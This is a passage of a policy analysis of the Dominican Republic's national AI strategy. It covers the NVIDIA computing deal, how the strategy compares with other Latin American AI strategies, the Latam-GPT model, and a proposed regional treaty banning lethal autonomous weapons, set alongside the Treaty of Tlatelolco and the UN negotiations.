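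The argument against the plan is that the government would replace many small forms of dependence with a large one. Engineers program NVIDIA's chips mainly through CUDA, the company's software platform. The more courses and applications the centre builds on CUDA, the more it would cost to change supplier. The US government can also restrict exports of advanced chips, so having the machines in Santo Domingo would not guarantee replacements or upgrades.

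The agreement is therefore more likely to increase Dominican skills than Dominican control. The contracts could increase that control if they gave the state ownership of the machines, let it choose which models to run and required courses in tools that work on other companies' chips. OGTIC already proposed open source in the ENIA as the general principle for AI systems in both the public and private sectors, and the government could apply that principle to whatever the centre develops.

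Two other agreements also involve a partner from outside Latin America. In February 2026 Google presented a plan for a digital exchange port and a ring of submarine cables, which Dominican Today (2026) describes as the country's first international ring. Abinader said it would put the country at the centre of information exchange between North, Central and South America. The country's location gives this version of the hub a practical basis, but an exchange port moves data between networks and does not by itself create an industry that processes it.

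In November the government signed agreements with the United Arab Emirates on AI training and digital learning. Rosario (2026), in *RD firma acuerdo con Emiratos Árabes Unidos para formar a dominicanos*, reports that they include a digital education programme for 130,000 students and 25,000 teachers. Having several foreign partners makes the country less dependent on any one of them, but also gives the government more promises to coordinate. Acento's *La inteligencia artificial impulsa al mundo*, an opinion piece, argues that the country must turn its agreements into productive capacity before the next industrial cycles take shape.

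### How the ENIA compares with other strategies

García Periche is not known to have compared the ENIA with other national strategies, so the comparison that follows should not be attributed to him.

| Country | Main documents | Lead body | Milestone in AI legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominican Republic | ENIA, 2023 | OGTIC and the Innovation Cabinet | A senator's guidelines for a law |
| Chile | National AI Policy, 2021; update, 2024 | Science ministry | Government bill, 2024 |
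| Brazil | AI strategy, 2021; AI plan, 2024 | Science ministry | Senate vote for a bill, 2024 |
| Colombia | Digital transformation and AI policy, 2019; AI policy, 2025 | National Planning Department | Government bill, 2025 |
| Costa Rica | AI strategy, 2024 | Science ministry | Legislators' bill, 2023 |

In his foreword to the ENIA, Abinader calls the Dominican Republic the first country in Central America to launch an AI strategy. The country is in the Caribbean but belongs to SICA, so calling it Central American is defensible in political terms. Costa Rica published its strategy a year later, and no earlier strategy from another SICA member is known. The Dominican Republic was not the first in Latin America as a whole, since Colombia, Brazil and Chile all launched strategies earlier. The Org's career profile *Jean García Periche* credits García Periche with developing "the region's first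 national AI strategy" without defining the region.

The strategies differ more in funding. Brazil's 2024 plan provides for 23 billion reais (about $4 billion at the time) over four years, including a supercomputer meant to rank among the five most powerful in the world. Colombia's 2025 policy budgets about 479 billion pesos (roughly $115 million) up to 2030. That is less than 3% of the Brazilian amount, but others can measure Colombian ministries' spending against it. The ENIA has no total budget, although its Data Hub would require expensive equipment.

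Brazil's plan is also a problem for the Dominican hub idea. A country with a large home market can keep a supercomputer busy with its own companies and universities, then sell any spare capacity. Private investment widens the gap. La Nación reports that Amazon has promised $1.8 billion for data centres in Brazil. The Dominican Republic is unlikely to win on size, so it would need a narrower advantage, such as fast connections to the Caribbean and the United States.

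The latest *Latin American Index of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) and the UN's economic commission for the region (ECLAC), compares countries more broadly. It combines indicators into scores from 0 to 100 in three areas: enabling factors such as infrastructure, data and talent; research, development and adoption; and governance. Chile, Brazil and Uruguay score above 60 overall, which puts them in the top group. The Dominican Republic is in the middle group with Colombia and Costa Rica.

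Small differences in score are not very informative, because they depend on which indicators the compilers choose and how they weight them. CENIA also helps to rate the country that finances it, which ranks first, although ECLAC's participation provides some check. The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, lists global alternatives from Stanford University, Oxford Insights and the International Monetary Fund. None of these indices measures whether neighbouring countries want to buy computing services from Santo Domingo.

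### Latam-GPT, a different form of cooperation

Latam-GPT is a large language model, a system that learns to produce text by training on large collections of writing. CENIA leads the project, and more than 50 institutions have helped to develop it, according to RedCLARA's *Collaboration Could Be the Latin American Model for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). CENIA's director, Álvaro Soto, wants the region to participate in the AI revolution instead of only watching it. García Periche expressed a similar aim in his launch remarks, but Latam 4.0 started with a coalition and a plan for future projects, while CENIA gave its partners a specific product to build.

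This approach avoids some of the ENIA's difficulties. A university can contribute texts or expertise to a model without its government joining a new agency or agreeing to store national data in another country. The model is also easier to judge, because users can compare its answers with those of competing models.

Latam-GPT's limitation is money. Alejandro Barros, a professor at the University of Chile, told the news agency AFP that the model's tiny budget gave it "no chance" of competing with the major AI models, in a report SpaceDaily carried. He is right if the aim is to match their general abilities, but a narrower aim is more realistic. Roberto Musso, a Chilean entrepreneur, told AFP that his company, Digevo, planned to use Latam-GPT for customer service at airlines or retailers because it recognises regional slang and idioms. One company's plan is weak evidence of demand, and a business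 could also adapt a foreign model with techniques such as LoRA.

CENIA, the Chilean centre, has entered the Dominican market through a partnership with Tabuga, a Dominican technology consultancy, to promote AI in the country, according to Central Noticias' *Tabuga y CENIA se unen para impulsar inteligencia artificial en RD*. Tabuga wants to connect Dominican businesses with regional innovation. The expertise comes from Chile, whereas the ENIA's goal was for the Dominican Republic to supply AI services to its neighbours.

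## The proposed Latin American ban on autonomous weapons

García Periche's most specific known proposal is a treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons in Latin America. In the University of Oxford profile, he writes that he is leading "IA por la Vida" (AI for Life), the initiative to develop the treaty. Its principle is that "no machine should have the final decision about who lives or dies", and he wants Latin America to pioneer the use of AI to improve life rather than to kill. The profile does not name any supporting government or give a timetable. García Periche is not known to have explained the campaign in any other text.

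### The matching promise in the ENIA

OGTIC made a similar commitment in the ENIA. Under Objective 1.2.5, the Dominican Republic would ban the use of AI as a weapon of war within the country, especially in autonomous weapons, and promote a Latin American treaty with the same aim. It would also raise awareness of the risks and press for the treaty in international forums. The action plan lists the ban and the treaty as separate measures, apparently dated 2025 and 2024 respectively.

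The objective and García Periche's principle cover different things. An officer who picks a target from a list compiled by software is using AI in war but still makes the final decision. The principle would allow this, while the objective might not, depending on what counts as a weapon. But a ban on weapons of war might not apply to the police, whereas the principle covers any machine that could kill.

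Even so, this is the closest match between García Periche's own writing and the ENIA. A weapons treaty is an unusual subject for a national AI strategy, and the project's expert consultant has campaigned for one. He may well have proposed the objective. But the profile is undated, so he could have started the campaign after the launch and taken the idea from the strategy. Objective 1.2.5 does not include the campaign's name or principle, and the profile does not mention a domestic ban or the nuclear treaty that OGTIC used as its model.

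Three years before the ENIA, *Los riesgos de las armas autónomas* (2020), a briefing by the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, had already connected the issue with Latin America's part in negotiating the global treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Any official or participant in the working sessions could have suggested a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### The Treaty of Tlatelolco

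The model for the proposed ban is the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American governments opened for signature in Mexico City in 1967, less than five years after the Cuban missile crisis. All 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean have joined. They may use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. They may not test, use, make, acquire, store or deploy nuclear weapons, and they must prevent others from doing so on their territory.

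The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies compliance. Each party signs a safeguards agreement with the agency, whose inspectors check nuclear material against the country's records and can carry out special inspections if a breach is suspected. Parties also report to OPANAL, a regional agency based in Mexico City.

Countries outside the region joined through two protocols. Under Protocol I, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Netherlands apply the ban to their territories in the zone. Under Protocol II, the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China agree to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. All of these countries have ratified the protocols that apply to them, some with declarations on how they interpret their obligations.

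OGTIC is wrong to claim that Latin America is the only continent with a complete treaty against developing nuclear weapons. South Pacific countries signed the Treaty of Rarotonga in 1985, and African countries signed the Treaty of Pelindaba in 1996. Southeast Asia and Central Asia have similar treaties. Latin America was the first inhabited region to create a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and others followed, which is a better argument for a regional ban on autonomous weapons than OGTIC's.

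### How autonomous weapons differ from nuclear weapons

The Treaty of Tlatelolco defines a nuclear weapon by its physics, as a device that can release nuclear energy in an uncontrolled way and is suited to warlike use, whereas autonomy depends on how a weapon operates. According to the United Nations' *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2024), a summary of governments' views, there was no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon, but several governments thought that negotiations could start without an exact one.

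Lutiana Valadares Fernandes Barbosa, a Brazilian federal public defender who has written a book on the subject, described four levels of autonomy at a workshop in Bogotá in May 2026. Gutiérrez (2026) describes her talk in *Décimotercera Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor sobre Regulación de Inteligencia Artificial en Colombia*. The last column of the table applies García Periche's principle to her levels, though he is not known to have done so himself.

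| Level | Human role | Does the principle forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Automated | Programs fixed, predictable responses | Unclear |
| Semi-autonomous | Authorises the use of force | No |
| Supervised autonomous | Watches and can intervene | Probably |
| Fully autonomous | None after activation | Yes |

The difficult cases fall between these levels. If an operator has two seconds to approve each target, the operator formally makes the final decision but may only be confirming the machine's choice. Several governments told the United Nations that such nominal human input was not enough. Others wanted to exempt some air and missile defences because they are defensive and use predictable algorithms. A system that shoots down only missiles does not decide which people die, so García Periche's principle would probably allow it.

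Verification is even harder. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, but a drone that needs a person's approval to fire may be physically identical to one that does not. A software update could remove the need for approval after the inspectors had left. Inspectors could ask to see the code and the records of who authorised each attack, but armies would be reluctant to share them. According to Gutiérrez, Valadares suggested internal audits by a state body separate from the one that decides to deploy the weapon. This would protect military secrets, but neighbouring countries would have to trust the auditor.

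A treaty can still be useful without strict inspections. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines relies mainly on states' own reports. A Latin American ban could work the same way, although it would give governments less assurance than Tlatelolco does.

Autonomous weapons also differ from nuclear weapons in that armed groups may be able to build them. No Latin American cartel could realistically build a nuclear weapon, but drones are cheap, and software that recognises a person or vehicle is easier to copy than a uranium enrichment plant. Borras (2026), in slides on AI and security, points to Mexican cartels that use drones, and to drone attacks and smuggling in Ecuador's prisons, though these examples do not show that the drones chose their own targets. GRULAC (2023), the Latin American and Caribbean group in the Inter-Parliamentary Union, also warns in a resolution of autonomous weapons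 spreading to non-state actors. A treaty binds only states, so its members would need to make possession a crime and control the sale of components.

The protocols would also be hard to copy. Tlatelolco needed promises from five nuclear powers, but many more countries are developing autonomous weapons. In Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham, who both work on arms at a human rights organisation, name ten countries that are investing heavily in these weapons, including the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Turkey. None of the ten is in Latin America.

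### The Belén communiqué and the UN talks

Latin American governments had taken a common position on autonomous weapons before the ENIA's launch. In February 2023, Costa Rica hosted the region's first intergovernmental conference on the subject, where more than 30 countries adopted the Belén communiqué. They agreed to promote the "urgent negotiation" of a binding international treaty "with prohibitions and regulations", and called meaningful human control essential to keeping people and states accountable.

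Many at the conference shared the principle behind García Periche's campaign. Docherty, speaking for Human Rights Watch (2023), said that machines cannot understand the value of human life and should not make life-and-death decisions. She focused on weapons that target people and weapons that operate without meaningful human control. As Just Security reports, she also raised their use in policing and border control, which OGTIC's wording might not cover.

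The Belén governments wanted a treaty open to the whole world, while García Periche and OGTIC proposed a Latin American one. The governments also asked for a mixture of bans and rules, not a ban on every autonomous weapon. Similarly, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) calls for a ban on the most unacceptable weapons and argues that clear rules would also help developers avoid legal risks and expensive redesigns.

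The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. They began in 2014 and produced eleven guiding principles in 2019, but the convention works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. Supporters of a treaty therefore turned to the UN General Assembly, where countries vote. Gutiérrez records that a resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 152 votes to 4 in 2023, and another by 166 to 3 in 2024. These majorities show broad concern, but neither resolution banned the weapons.

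UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations on an agreement. Before a week-long conference in Geneva in November, Brazil, Mexico and Panama joined four other countries in proposing that these negotiations begin. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

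The proposal failed. On 21 November, participants agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement but accepted that people could view it more negatively.

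### The Dominican position and Colombia's bill

In 2024 the Dominican government joined two group submissions to the United Nations on autonomous weapons, one with 21 other Ibero-American countries and one with 13 partners from several regions, but did not send its own. It was not among the initial sponsors of the draft resolution in the United Nations' *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2025), although Brazil, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Mexico and Venezuela were. Governments can support a resolution without sponsoring it, so this does not show that it opposed the text.

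In its own statement that year, soon after the agreement with NVIDIA, the Dominican delegation told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that autonomous weapons should be addressed within a multilateral framework that promotes responsibility, transparency and peaceful innovation. The delegation praised the NVIDIA agreement and mentioned the ENIA, but did not mention a domestic ban or a Latin American treaty, though this would have been a natural occasion to promote both.

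There is no known Dominican law that bans autonomous weapons, and no known draft of the regional treaty. Gutiérrez also told the Bogotá workshop that Colombia was the only Latin American country with a bill specifically to ban and regulate these weapons. If he was right, the Dominican Congress had no such bill in May 2026, after both of the ENIA's dates had passed.

Colombia's Bill 368 of 2025 would ban lethal autonomous weapons and regulate semi-autonomous ones. Alejandro Toro, a member of the Chamber of Representatives who co-wrote the bill, considers the former unacceptable and the latter inevitable. He argues that since Colombia already bans anti-personnel mines, which a victim must physically trigger, it has even more reason to ban weapons that can decide to kill.

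Toro also draws on 15 years of running a foundation in conflict zones. Colombia's violence escalated gradually, through massacres, disappearances and the "false positives" (civilians whom soldiers killed and presented as enemy fighters). He fears automated killing could repeat this pattern faster and on a larger scale. The bill was still before Congress in May. Toro told the workshop that such proposals struggle because legislators know little about AI, face more immediate demands such as infrastructure, and think the danger is far off.

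Brazil's general AI bill instead includes a ban on developing, deploying or using AI systems as autonomous weapons. The Dominican Congress could do the same in the AI law it has begun to discuss, without waiting for a separate bill or a treaty.

### Is a regional treaty worth pursuing?

Supporters of the Belén communiqué argue that regional action can set an example. *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, by the British campaign group Article 36, describes the communiqué as a model for other regional groups and notes that it brought in Caribbean states with no seat in the Geneva forum. The ICRC's *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026) reports that Caribbean and West African governments have since called for a binding treaty too, and that delegations from poorer countries fear that foreign powers will test autonomous weapons on their people.

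A common position also gives small countries more weight in negotiations. Docherty and Wareham argued in Just Security that like-minded states should leave the consensus forum, because countries that decide by vote have negotiated strong treaties in 15 months or less. They were arguing for a global treaty, but the failure in Geneva makes their argument relevant to a regional one too. Latin American governments do not need Russian or US consent to bind themselves. Tlatelolco came a year before the global Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, so a regional agreement need not compete with a global one.

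The main objection is that such a treaty would bind countries that are not leading the development of these weapons. Toro himself said that neither governments nor technology companies would stop voluntarily. As an example, he said that a US operation in Venezuela had used Anthropic's AI model Claude through the software company Palantir, despite Anthropic's contractual limits on military use. He did not describe a weapon selecting its own targets, so even a protocol modelled on Tlatelolco's might not have applied. The United States and Russia have also resisted a binding treaty for years, so they are unlikely to sign such a protocol soon.

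Another objection is that an army facing cartels with armed drones could argue that it needs weapons that react faster than a person can. This argument is reasonable for systems that shoot down drones but much weaker for weapons that attack people. Gang members wear civilian clothes and live among civilians, which makes them hard to distinguish from them, a problem Valadares also raised. A government that used such weapons in its own cities would put its own citizens at risk.

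A narrower treaty would therefore have a better chance than OGTIC's ban on AI as a weapon of war. It could forbid weapons that select and attack people without human authorisation, allow defences against drones and missiles, and require members to punish private possession. Toro said Ukraine had developed autonomous weapons because it faced a stronger army and had less foreign help. This suggests that Latin American governments would find it easier to give up such weapons before a conflict makes them seem necessary.
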